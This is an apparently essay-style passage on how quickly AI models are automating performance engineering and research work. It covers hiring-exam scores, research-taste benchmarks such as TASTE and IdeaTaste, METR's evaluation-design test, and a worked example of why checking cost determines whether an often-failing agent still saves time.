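Models' final scores, however, show no such break and have kept doubling every 14.6 months. A likely reason is that late improvements take a much larger budget. On the hiring exam, Opus 5 needed four times the budget to get from 1,016 cycles to 960. A model that reached 960 on the smaller budget would have a multiplier of four, but its program would be only about 6% faster than the one Opus 5 wrote on that budget. A company that is short of chips would care more about the multiplier, and one that wants the best possible result would care more about the final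 score.

TasteVal still gives the model a fixed problem and a score. Models do worse when they have to judge which problems are worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to propose research from papers available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

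Both of those tests use human choices as the standard, so a model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points for it. METR instead asked whether it could use what the models made, and got a similar result. It had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful. Newsroom America reports that the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, are improving on this task, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar".

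### Why the measurements disagree

Models can speed up work even if they often fail, because a failed attempt can waste little time. This may be why models could nearly double the pace of progress at Anthropic while OpenAI's agents fail more than half of their three-hour tasks, though the two companies also use different models.

Suppose an engineer gives an agent a series of three-hour tasks and it completes 46% of them. The engineer takes 20 minutes to check each result and redoes the failures by hand. The average task then takes the engineer 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours. The engineer works about 1.5 times as fast, even though the agent fails more than half the time. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to slightly more than three hours, and the engineer would be faster without the agent.

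Checking a solution to the hiring exam takes seconds, so a harness could make use of many failed attempts. This made the exam especially well suited to a model. Checking a kernel that uses lower-precision numbers could require a training run of several weeks. Such a kernel may take no more skill to write than a good exam solution, but the company can't let an agent try a hundred versions and keep the best.

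The evidence from 2026 therefore supports parts of both readings. Progress has spread well beyond the exam, to choosing experiments and to some tasks that take a person a few days, and it has come faster than most informed people predicted. But it has mostly been in work that a computer can score. Models are also improving at work that people have to judge, though from a much lower level. I expect the order in which models take over performance engineering to depend more on how easy each kind of work is to check than on how hard people find it to do. Models would then take over fixing reproducible bugs before designing systems whose flaws take months to appear.

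Anthropic's continued hiring of performance engineers is only weak evidence that models aren't automating the work. When models can do most of a job, the remaining tasks limit how much gets done, so people who can do them become more valuable for a time. A company might well keep paying $850,000 until shortly before it stopped needing anyone. The size of Anthropic's performance engineering team relative to the number of chips it looks after would be better evidence. If the company's computing capacity grew several times over and the team stayed the same size, models would have taken on work that once required new engineers, even though nobody had lost a job.
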